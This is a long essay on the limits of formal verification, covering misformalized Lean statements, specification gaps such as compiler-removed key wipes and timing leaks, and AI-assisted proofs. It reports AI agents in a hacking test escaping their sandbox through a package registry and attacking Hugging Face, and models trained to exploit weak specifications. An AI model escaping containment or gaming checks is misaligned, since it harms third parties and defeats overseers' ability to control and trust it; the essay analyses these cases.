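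The audit also shows how hard these judgements are, because one of them is wrong. It concerns a textbook exercise about linear maps that assumes a vector space has finite dimension. The Lean version omits this assumption, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs it. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, but it is still true, because the proof requires only that every subspace has a complement. That follows in any dimension from the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms.

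### Open problems that turned out to be other problems

A misformalization distorts the score when it occurs in a benchmark, and it can lead people to think an open problem has been solved when it hasn't.

Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved used the word "density", which has several meanings. For example, whole numbers with an odd number of digits make up 100% of the numbers up to 9, about 9% of those up to 99, and about 91% of those up to 999, and the share keeps swinging. The natural density of a set is the value that this share settles to, so this set has none. Its lower density, the limit of the low points, is 1/11, and its upper density is 10/11.

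Problem 125 is about sums of two numbers, one written in base 3 and the other in base 4, each using only the digits 0 and 1. The question is whether these sums have positive density. If "density" means natural density, someone could answer "no" by showing that the share of whole numbers that are such sums has no limit, without showing that the sums are ever rare. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent found proofs for problem 125 and the first part of problem 741 with natural density. People then changed the wording to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in problem 741, and the agent solved the new versions too, proving that the sums in problem 125 have a lower density of zero.

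A similar case arose with a problem from Ben Green's list of open problems. Problem 57 is whether two particular spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately solve that version. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample based on a group with three elements. The researchers stated this claim in Lean, and the agent proved it.

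The early answers in these cases were useful because they prompted someone to settle what the question was. In a less flattering case, Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, solved a weaker formulation of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. They also mention a missing hypothesis in the Lean version of problem 56, and a condition in problem 480 that applied to m when it should have applied to n.

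A dispute on SeqFan, a mailing list about integer sequences, shows how quickly a specialist can catch such errors. In August, Adamczewski (2026) told the list about the results of OEIS Open in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*. Less than three hours later, Antti Karttunen replied that one of the disproofs was "certainly false" because of a confusion between two sequences. Adamczewski answered that the error in such cases was probably in the Lean statement, which a language model had written months earlier. The agents had only tried to settle the statements they received.

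Another member, D. S. McNeil, found a conjecture that a certain sequence is defined for every positive whole number n. The Lean version also included n = 0, and the agent used that case to disprove it. A second model generated an English explanation of the proof, which noted that this did not disprove the original conjecture.

### Gaming, or an honest answer to the wrong question?

In the sense used for GenProg, all of these could count as gaming, since the proofs passed the check without answering the intended question. But the cases differ in what else the system could have done. GenProg could have produced a program that sorts. The CombiBench model could have written a real proof about ubiquitous words, which would also have proved the faulty statement, so using the contradiction was a shortcut. The agent that used n = 0 was given a false statement, so a disproof was the only correct answer.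 Calling that gaming seems unfair, though the agent could have pointed out the mismatch.

This makes no difference to the person who posed the conjecture, which is still open either way, but it matters more to someone deciding how much to trust a collection of results. The statements were fixed before the search began, so the prover could exploit an error but not create one. Even so, faulty statements can be overrepresented among the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy, and that a prover settles 45 of these and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Then 32% of its results are for faulty statements, although only 5% of the statements were faulty. If a better prover settles 475 of the correct statements, the share falls to about 9%. With an unsound checker, a stronger search may just find more bad answers, but here the number of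 faulty statements limits the number of bad results.

The limit disappears if the same system writes the statement and the proof. A system rewarded whenever a paper comes with a Lean proof could earn the reward more easily by weakening the theorem. Xena's review of OpenAI's October release gives no evidence of such gaming, but it shows the kind of mismatch to look for. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had, and Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were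 finished.

### Why mathematics often keeps the gap small

Still, many mathematical statements are short enough for people to check even when the proofs are not. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, while the theorem itself takes one or two. Conjectures about integer sequences are also fairly safe because, as Adamczewski notes, they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

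The comparison is less favourable when a statement needs new definitions, because the reader has to check those too. *AI-assisted formal proofs for static and time-dependent density functional theory on lattices* (2026) formalizes results from quantum physics. It has 262 definitions and warns that its theorems are only as good as the definitions they use. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Mathlib. Ordinary mathematical language doesn't always settle what a definition should be. M. F. Hasler pointed out on SeqFan that "positive" includes zero in French, and that only some authors assume multiplication in a "ring" is commutative.

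Shared definitions reduce this work. Experts review what goes into Mathlib, and many people then use it, so a wrong definition is likely to cause trouble for someone trying to prove a familiar fact. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute 2025), Lean users discuss extending this to open problems. Jason Rute proposes agreed "challenge files", each stating one open problem in Lean, so that everyone who claims a solution must prove the same statement. Timothy Chow thinks this is realistic for famous problems but much less so for an ordinary lemma in a new paper, where an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the text.

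**Test lemmas.** People can also test a definition by proving facts that should follow from it. AlphaProof Nexus's check on the first few terms of each OEIS sequence was one such test. The physics project had a subtler problem, because the rules for electrons moving between sites contain plus and minus signs that are easy to get wrong. The project determined the signs by proving that its definitions give the known answer for electrons that don't affect one another, whose total energy is the sum of their separate energies.

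A test lemma would also have caught the CombiBench error, because any attempt to prove that the word …ababab… has minimal period 2 under the benchmark's hypotheses would have failed at N′ = 0. But test lemmas cover only what somebody thinks to test. For example, two different sequences can start with the same terms, so checking the first few doesn't rule out a mix-up like the one Karttunen reported.

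**A difficult proof is evidence for the statement.** The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the groups from which every finite group can be built. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. Xena considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof is weak evidence against definitions that are too loose, because a definition that every group satisfied would make the theorem easier to prove.

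**If a prover quickly settles a question that specialists have failed to answer, the formal statement may be wrong.** Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that an agent settled for less than $5, and the two faulty disproofs on SeqFan had cost about $1 or less. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) has a reviewer look for mistranslations in Lean versions of published theorems, and treats any simple proof or disproof as a sign of one. People then check the reviewer's suggestions. Looking for easy proofs can't catch a wrong statement that is as hard to prove as the right one.

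### Can a machine compare the two versions?

The most direct check is to give a language model both versions and ask whether they match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this with 92 problems, many with known errors, and asked separately about six kinds of error for each problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were right. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of its warnings were right. Both models did best when the translation used the wrong definition or left something out, and did badly on mistakes in the logic, such as contradictory hypotheses.

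These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Even the 2025 models are useful for screening, because they can flag errors that people might otherwise miss, and people can discard the false alarms. They aren't good enough to replace human reviewers. A prover is better for finding contradictory hypotheses, since it can try to derive a contradiction and have the kernel check the proof.

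Lean can also check whether two formal statements are equivalent, as AlphaProof's developers did when they had an expert's version to compare a translation with. A new problem has no expert version, but someone could have two models translate it independently and then try to prove the translations equivalent. If the translations are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, but even equivalent translations may share the same misreading of the problem.

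### What the Yang–Mills reviewers had to decide

OpenAI's October 2026 proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory is the clearest example of what people still have to do after the machine check. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which Jaffe and Witten describe in ordinary mathematical language in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*.

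Turning that description into a Lean theorem is much harder than stating Fermat's Last Theorem, because the basic concepts have no agreed formal definitions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) jokes that someone who asks Lean to define a quantum field theory gets `sorry`, which is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or definition.

OpenAI gave its material to five physicists, including Jaffe, to review before publication. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement in Lean matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal treatment. They could do much of this before reviewing the rest of the material, which ran to 1,147 pages according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de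 vérifier la preuve secrète*.

On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that a computer could determine whether the proof was valid, but that the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers had to devise stronger tests, which the construction passed.

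Their statement doesn't describe the weakness, but an earlier result shows how one can arise. Physicists have lists of axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy, so a natural first attempt would be to prove that some theory satisfies them. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had already proved in Lean that the free bosonic field in four dimensions satisfies one such list. Particles in a free field never interact, unlike those in Yang–Mills theory. The free field would therefore be enough to prove a theorem that required only the axioms, much as the empty list satisfies a weak sorting specification. OpenAI's theorem may have been much closer than that to what was meant.

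The reviewers needed about a month, partly because they also checked whether OpenAI had properly credited the earlier work its proof relies on. They concluded that it had not. The Lean organizations had endorsed the Riemann proof in a day, but they could use a statement that experts had examined for years. For Yang–Mills theory, the reviewers first had to work out what statement would be sufficient.

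## What the specification leaves out: speed, timing leaks and the surrounding machine

A specification is wrong if one of its conditions doesn't express what its author meant, as in CombiBench's definition of a minimal period. It leaves out a property if its conditions are right but none of them covers that property.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an example of each in software with machine-checked proofs. The wrong condition was in a test program for Chapar, a data store that runs on several servers. In the test, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The condition checked the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

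IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues switched off duplicate removal by changing only seven lines of code, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug because, in their understanding, the consistency property they had proved didn't include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

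Someone who reads a specification line by line may spot a wrong condition, but a missing one is harder to notice because there is no text to check. Some omissions are also deliberate. STOKE's definition of equivalence covers only live outputs, so a rewrite may use different instructions and take a different amount of time. If the specification fixed those as well, no rewrite could be faster than the original. Since superoptimizers need some omissions to find faster code, the difficulty is telling which ones are harmless.

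### Speed is measured, not proved

These specifications don't cover the speed of the new code. CryptOpt searches for fast cryptographic code, but the final theorem in *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) concerns only correctness. Its statement includes little beyond the input program and a formal description of x86 assembly. The search has to estimate the code's speed or measure it by running the code.

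STOKE estimates a program's running time by adding up the typical delays of its instructions, which can rank even tiny programs in the wrong order. Suppose program A contains four additions that each take one cycle, and none of them uses another's result. A processor that can do four additions at once finishes in one cycle. Program B contains three such additions, but each needs the previous result, so it takes three cycles. The estimate is 4 for A and 3 for B, so the search favours the slower program. Memory causes similar errors. Reading a value may take a few cycles if it is in the processor's cache and hundreds if it isn't, but the estimate is the same either way.

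STOKE corrects some of these errors at the end by re-ranking candidates by measured time, but it does this only for the best-scoring fifth. A fast program with a bad estimate may never be timed.

When Mankowitz and colleagues trained AlphaDev on measured running time instead of program length, each measurement covered 10,000 random inputs. They scored a program by the fifth percentile of its measured times, close to its fastest, because most disturbances, such as interruptions by other programs, can only slow a run down. They used ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison. Timing is slow, so the network predicted the running time during the search, and the system timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

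The fifth percentile removes noise, but it also measures a program's speed under nearly ideal conditions. Cache misses count as noise in this measurement, but in a busy application they may be a normal part of the running time.

A benchmark's result also depends on the inputs. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* tested quicksort with AlphaDev's routines for sorting six to eight numbers. The routines made almost no difference on random arrays at any size tested, but they made quicksort about 1.5 times as fast on sorted arrays, even with a million elements. Results also depend on the processor. Kuepper and colleagues report CryptOpt's speed records for Intel's 12th and 13th generations of processors, not for x86 in general.

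These errors are fairly mild when a sound checker has approved the code, because the worst result is a correct program that is slower than claimed. Anyone who doubts the speedup can time both versions on their own machine.

### Correct code that leaks a secret

Security failures are harder to notice, because the program keeps returning the right answers. Here is a small C function that uses a secret key and then erases it:

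```c
int unlock(void) {
  int key = read_key();
  int result = use(key);
  key = 0;               /* wipe the key */
  return result;
}
```

The wipe protects the key in case a fault elsewhere in the program later exposes old memory. But nothing reads `key` after that line, so an optimizing compiler may delete the line as useless. GCC does this by default whenever optimization is on, as D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) point out in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. Researchers have formally proved this optimization correct, and the proofs are right because the function returns the same result with or without the wipe. D'Silva, Payer and Song use the term "correctness-security gap" for cases like this, in which a correct and correctly implemented optimization breaks a security guarantee in the source code.

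A superoptimizer would probably delete the wipe too. The memory that held the key is not a live output, so the validator can prove the two versions equivalent, and the version without the wipe runs faster.

Compilers can also remove security checks. Before a program reserves memory for a list, it may multiply the number of items by the size of each and check whether the result overflowed. C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens and remove the check. The same rule lets equivalence checkers ignore runs in which a program reads past the end of an array.

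People disagree about who is at fault. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, says that compiler developers expect programmers to know the language rules and all the assumptions behind them, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

Running time can also reveal a secret. Suppose a function must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. With an ordinary `if`, the processor follows a different path for each value, and an attacker whose program shares the machine may be able to tell which path it took. Cryptographers therefore write something like

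(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

where the mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The function now performs the same operations for both values. This style is called constant-time programming.

The two versions return the same output for every input, so a compiler may replace the safe one with the unsafe one. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) looked for such replacements in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six types of processor with many versions of GCC and LLVM, producing 44,604 test targets. They then ran each target with different secret keys, holding all other randomness fixed, and compared the branches it took and the memory addresses it accessed.

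Schneider and colleagues found differences that depended on the key on every type of processor, with both compilers and at every optimization level. Some were in code whose developers had formally verified that the source had no such leaks. The compilers had usually recognized certain arithmetic patterns and replaced them with branches or memory accesses. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences may be impossible to exploit. But they recorded only eight runs per target, so they probably missed others.

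### Putting secrecy into the specification

A specification can require constant-time behaviour. Let trace(P, x, k) be the list of branches that program P takes and memory addresses it uses, in order, when it runs on public input x and secret k. The extra condition is

trace(P, x, k) = trace(P, x, k′), for every x and every pair of secrets k and k′.

The version with `if` fails, because its trace changes with the secret bit, and the version with the mask passes. An SMT solver can search for an x, a k and a k′ that violate the condition, much as it searches for an input on which two programs differ. For code without jumps, like the programs the original STOKE handled, only the memory addresses can vary.

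D'Silva and colleagues suggest a more general method. They describe an observer who can see some part of the machine's state, and require that the original and optimized programs look the same to that observer. Changing what the observer can see changes the model of the machine but not the proof technique. If the observer sees only arguments and return values, the two programs look the same even when the optimizer has removed the wipe. If the observer can also see leftover memory, the proof of equivalence fails, because the original leaves a zero where the optimized version leaves the key.

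Timing leaks can be included in the specification by adding a clock to what the observer sees. Requiring a superoptimizer's rewrite to match the original would then be too strict, because any faster rewrite would fail. The condition on pairs of secrets avoids this problem because it only compares runs of the new program that differ in the secret.

Extra conditions can make checking much harder. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that a checker can decide in polynomial time whether removing useless assignments preserves a program's results. Whether the removal has added a leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. They therefore designed a cautious version of the optimization and proved that it adds no leaks. It relies on a sound but incomplete check, so it may keep some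 assignments that were safe to remove.

The trace condition also misses some leaks. On some processors, instructions such as division take longer for some numbers than for others, and a list of branches and addresses doesn't show this. Nor does it show power consumption or heat, which attackers have also used to extract secrets.

### Faults found around verified software

Tests of verified software show how much these omissions matter. Ten AI agents wrote one of the tested programs, lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, but the library's other proofs cover parts of the actual compression method.

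*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and let the agent set up the tests. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it had found two faults in code that the proofs didn't cover:

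- **A missing specification.** The part of lean-zip that opens archive files had no theorems. It trusted the size written in a file's header, so a tiny file that claimed to contain exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash.
- **A fault in the runtime.** A size calculation in Lean's runtime could overflow and reserve far too little memory, after which the program would write past the end. This affected every version of Lean released by then.

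The result is good for Lean, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than one might expect from the number of runs. Fuzzing of this sort detects crashes and memory errors, not wrongly decompressed data. Lean's type system already prevents most memory errors, even in code without proofs, and the unproved archive code had no memory errors of its own either.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for all kinds of faults in IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs.

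| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool could report that a false program had passed |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one |
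| The verified protocol | 0 | |

One of the 11 involved code generated from a verified function. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed another server. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

For comparison, they read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. Those systems are much larger and have far more users to report problems, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after eight months of looking is strong evidence that the proofs prevented them.

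Compilers show the same pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to test 11 C compilers. It found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Six of the CompCert bugs produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected the bad instructions. Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified optimizations, but it found errors in the same stage of every other compiler. About six processor-years of testing also produced no wrong code from the version of CompCert then under development.

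### Can people just add the missing clause?

Each of these omissions can be repaired. CompCert's developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. Oversized network messages could crash Verdi's servers, a problem IronFleet's developers had avoided by proving that their messages always fit. A clause requiring exactly-once execution would make IronFleet's verifier reject the seven-line change. If the verifier is sound, a new clause rules out everything that violates it, including violations nobody has imagined, so it is a much better repair than a patch that bans one trick.

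It is hard to know what to add to a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program, for example by disabling a statement, and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing something. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find damage that disabled duplicate removal and still passed.

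They also tested the specification by proving what it allows. For a simple counter running on IronFleet, they proved that the specification let a single request change the counter to any value, so it was missing a requirement. Both methods have limits. Damaging a program can reveal only missing requirements about things the program already does, and proving what a specification allows requires someone to think of the odd consequence first.

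No proof can establish that the list of clauses is complete. To prove that a specification covers everything people want, someone would first have to write all of that down as a second formal statement, whose own completeness would then be in question. The same problem limits Fonseca and colleagues' suggestion to verify applications together with the systems beneath them. Doing so tests the lower specification but leaves open whether the top one is right. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* likewise concludes that formal specifications are rarely complete. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the verified systems described above support it.

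For security, even a finished list can become incomplete. Schneider and colleagues note that future attacks may exploit parts of a processor that no earlier attack has used. A program that met every known secrecy condition would then leak without any change to its code.

One way to protect unlisted properties is to forbid changes. D'Silva and colleagues propose a keyword, `secure`, that would stop a compiler from changing how marked code stores data in memory, and another, `lockstep`, that would make the compiled code follow the source step by step. The programmer would not have to say which property each line protects, but would still have to know which lines to mark. Protecting the whole program avoids that problem but makes the program slower, by a factor of five in one such approach they cite.

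Superoptimizers are most likely to break an unlisted property when preserving it would slow the code down. People could therefore find such properties more easily by reviewing the instructions that a rewrite removes and asking what each was for. A deleted memory wipe or overflow check would stand out. A change from constant-time arithmetic to a branch would be harder to spot, especially in code that someone had made constant-time by accident.

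## Where a sound verifier cannot be built

Once somebody notices a missing clause about message sizes or secret-dependent branches, a program can check it. For many other things that people want, no useful checker exists. Rejecting everything is enough to be sound, so a useful verifier must also accept a fair share of the good candidates, at a price people can pay. Three obstacles can prevent that:

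- For many properties of programs, no verifier is both sound and complete, so a sound one has to reject some good programs.
- A proof may exist but cost too much to find.
- Nobody may know how to write the property as a formal statement, which leaves nothing to prove.

More computing power helps with cost but does little about the other two.

### What no algorithm can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a theorem whose modern form is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave, so it cannot exist.

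Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on a program's results, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property. "Always returns a sorted list" is one such property.

Equivalence runs into the same limit. Take any program P and define two functions:

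- A(n) returns 0.
- B(n) runs P for n steps, then returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't.

Both functions always finish, and they are equivalent exactly when P never stops. A checker that could decide equivalence for all programs could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. If P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, then proving that A and B are equivalent means proving Goldbach's conjecture.

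Programmers seldom write functions like B, and undecidability doesn't rule out a proof about any particular pair of programs. Equivalence checkers prove many real loops equivalent.

Strictly, these theorems are about machines with unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But even one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) conclude that for anyone defending a real system, this number is no different in practice from infinitely many.

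### "A proof exists" and "no exploit exists"

Kang and Kim compare two events from 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. The agents got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical papers, many with Lean code. In both cases, a model proposed candidates (exploits in the first, proofs in the second) and a program tested each one.

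The difference lies in what people wanted to be true. Let R(a, w) mean that the answer w passes the check for the problem a. There are then two kinds of claim:

- for some w, R(a, w) holds (logicians call this a Σ₁ statement);
- for every w, R(a, w) fails (a Π₁ statement).

A single proof is enough to show that a theorem is provable. The claim that a sandbox has no exploit covers every input and every length of run, so a million failed attacks rule out only those million cases. One successful attack refutes the claim, so an attacker, like a mathematician looking for a proof, needs to succeed only once.

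Suppose a search, however clever, tries a limited number of attacks on each program and reports "no exploit" if they all fail. Kang and Kim prove, under mild assumptions about what counts as a violation, that it must be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would produce an algorithm that decides safety for every program, and no such algorithm can exist.

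That there are infinitely many such programs doesn't show how common they are among the programs people use. If skilled attackers try for months to break a system and fail, that is real evidence of safety. Kang and Kim leave it out because they define assurance as all or nothing. But such evidence can mislead badly. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents still escaped by chaining together several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A failed search for a mathematical proof wastes only computing time, but after a failed search for vulnerabilities, people go on relying on a system that may be unsafe.

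A sandbox has the same problem. It blocks forbidden actions without proving anything about the program inside, but it works only if every way out passes through the part that does the blocking, which is also a claim about every case. The July agents left through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

### Making the system supply the proof

A proof can cover infinitely many runs without going through them. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0 and keeps adding 2, and the specification is that the counter never equals 7. The proof uses an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the run:

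1. The counter starts even.
2. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.
3. The number 7 is odd.

So the counter never reaches 7, however long the program runs. The proofs about loops in superoptimizers have the same form.

Checking an invariant takes a finite amount of work, even though finding one can be arbitrarily hard. A verifier can therefore avoid the undecidable problem of whether a program is safe if it requires a safety proof with each program, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. It then only has to check whether the proof is valid, and that check can be both sound and complete. Dahiya and Bansal likewise note that constructing a proof of equivalence is undecidable in general, but checking one is easier.

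The drawback of this arrangement is that the verifier rejects safe programs that come without a proof. For a few of them, no proof exists in the chosen logic. One example is a program that searches every possible proof in that logic and raises an alarm if it finds a proof of "False". If the logic is consistent, the program never raises the alarm, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no proof of this exists in the logic.

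Such programs are contrived. Far more often, a proof probably exists but the developer can't find it, perhaps because nobody fully understands why the program works. Kang and Kim advise developers to design a system so that they can prove it safe before anyone deploys it, instead of building it first and hoping to find a proof later. That restricts how people write programs, and every later change needs a new proof.

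### The price of a proof

Until recently, a proof about a large program took years of expert work. One example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Kleppmann reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009 and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, according to *PROMISE* (2026).

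AI has greatly reduced the human work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Claude agents wrote the proofs in Rocq. The project took the two researchers 102 days, less than one person-year even if both worked every day. They spent under $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The part of the proof about the kernel itself has about 725,000 lines, or 109 for each line of code, but length matters much less when no person has to write or read the proof.

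The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the theorems differ. If a user types `echo hello world` on xv6, the theorem allows only the output `hello world` or one of a list of errors. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, though Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it prints. They also haven't proved that one program can't leak data to another. But their proof covers the finished machine code running on several processors at once, including the details of how the hardware looks up memory.

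Proofs have also become easier to update when the code changes. The team updated its proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time, and the longest they could measure took 12.2 hours.

Other recent figures point the same way:

- Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent 4,257 lemmas from Iris, the library behind the xv6 proof, and it proved them all. People had already chosen and stated the lemmas, and the model may have seen the published proofs in training.
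- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports that AI agents wrote and verified security software with 49,280 separate facts to prove. Supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The prover could not detect some defects, which came to light through tests and human review.
- Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, put the cost of proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with an AI agent at $0.9 million to $1.8 million. They assumed $12.60 per goal, the average for one agent on several benchmarks. The xv6 bill suggests that this is too high, although a flat-rate subscription can buy more computing than the same money would at per-use prices.

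For software of this size, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to finding the proof, but people still have to spend time writing and reading the specification. The definitions behind the `echo` theorem, excluding the official model of the processor, fill 4,627 lines, about 70% of the length of xv6.

A weak specification also becomes more dangerous as proof search improves. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write verified Dafny programs. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but they had learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

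### Neural networks

A neural network is a program too, so people can prove things about it. A typical specification is that a small change to an image, such as slightly brighter pixels, never changes the network's answer.

A tiny network shows why this gets expensive. Its input is a number x between −1 and 1, and its output is

max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick checker finds that each part lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 2 and can't confirm the specification. But the specification is true, because one of the parts is always 0, so the output never exceeds 1. The checker can confirm this by treating positive and negative x separately.

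The quick check is sound but incomplete, and splitting makes it more complete but takes more work. Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, though good tools avoid most of them. Developers compare such tools in a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organizers still aimed to compare scalability and speed in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

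Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is much too big for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but its conclusions might then be false for the model that actually runs.

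Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide what to prove about a language model. They could formally state that its answer stays the same when one letter of the prompt changes, but not that its answer is good advice.

### Claims about the world

Lean can check that a bridge design satisfies a set of equations, but no proof can show that the equations correctly describe how the steel behaves. A proof about a model applies to the world only if the model is right, and people have to check that by observation.

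Kang and Kim apply this to the July escape. OpenAI's tests were in effect based on a model in which the package registry was only a channel for fetching software. The real registry could also be made to send its own requests to other servers. A proof that the sandbox was safe in that model would have been valid, and the agents would still have got out.

The xv6 project had the same problem on a smaller scale. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with an emulator and two real processor designs, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one was not. Their model of the disk completed requests in the order they arrived, while the emulator's disk sometimes changed the order, so the team had to correct the model and redo part of the proof. Engineers design computer hardware to follow written rules, which weather, bodies and markets don't have, so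 hardware is about the easiest part of the physical world to model.

Goals that depend on what people value are harder still. A specification for a power grid has to include how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and whose supply goes first in a shortage. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* treats such choices as an open research problem, because the people affected disagree and may not fully know their own preferences. Careful consultation might produce a formal rule that most of them accept. A verifier could then enforce the rule, but it couldn't determine whether they were right to accept it.

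### Guaranteed safe AI

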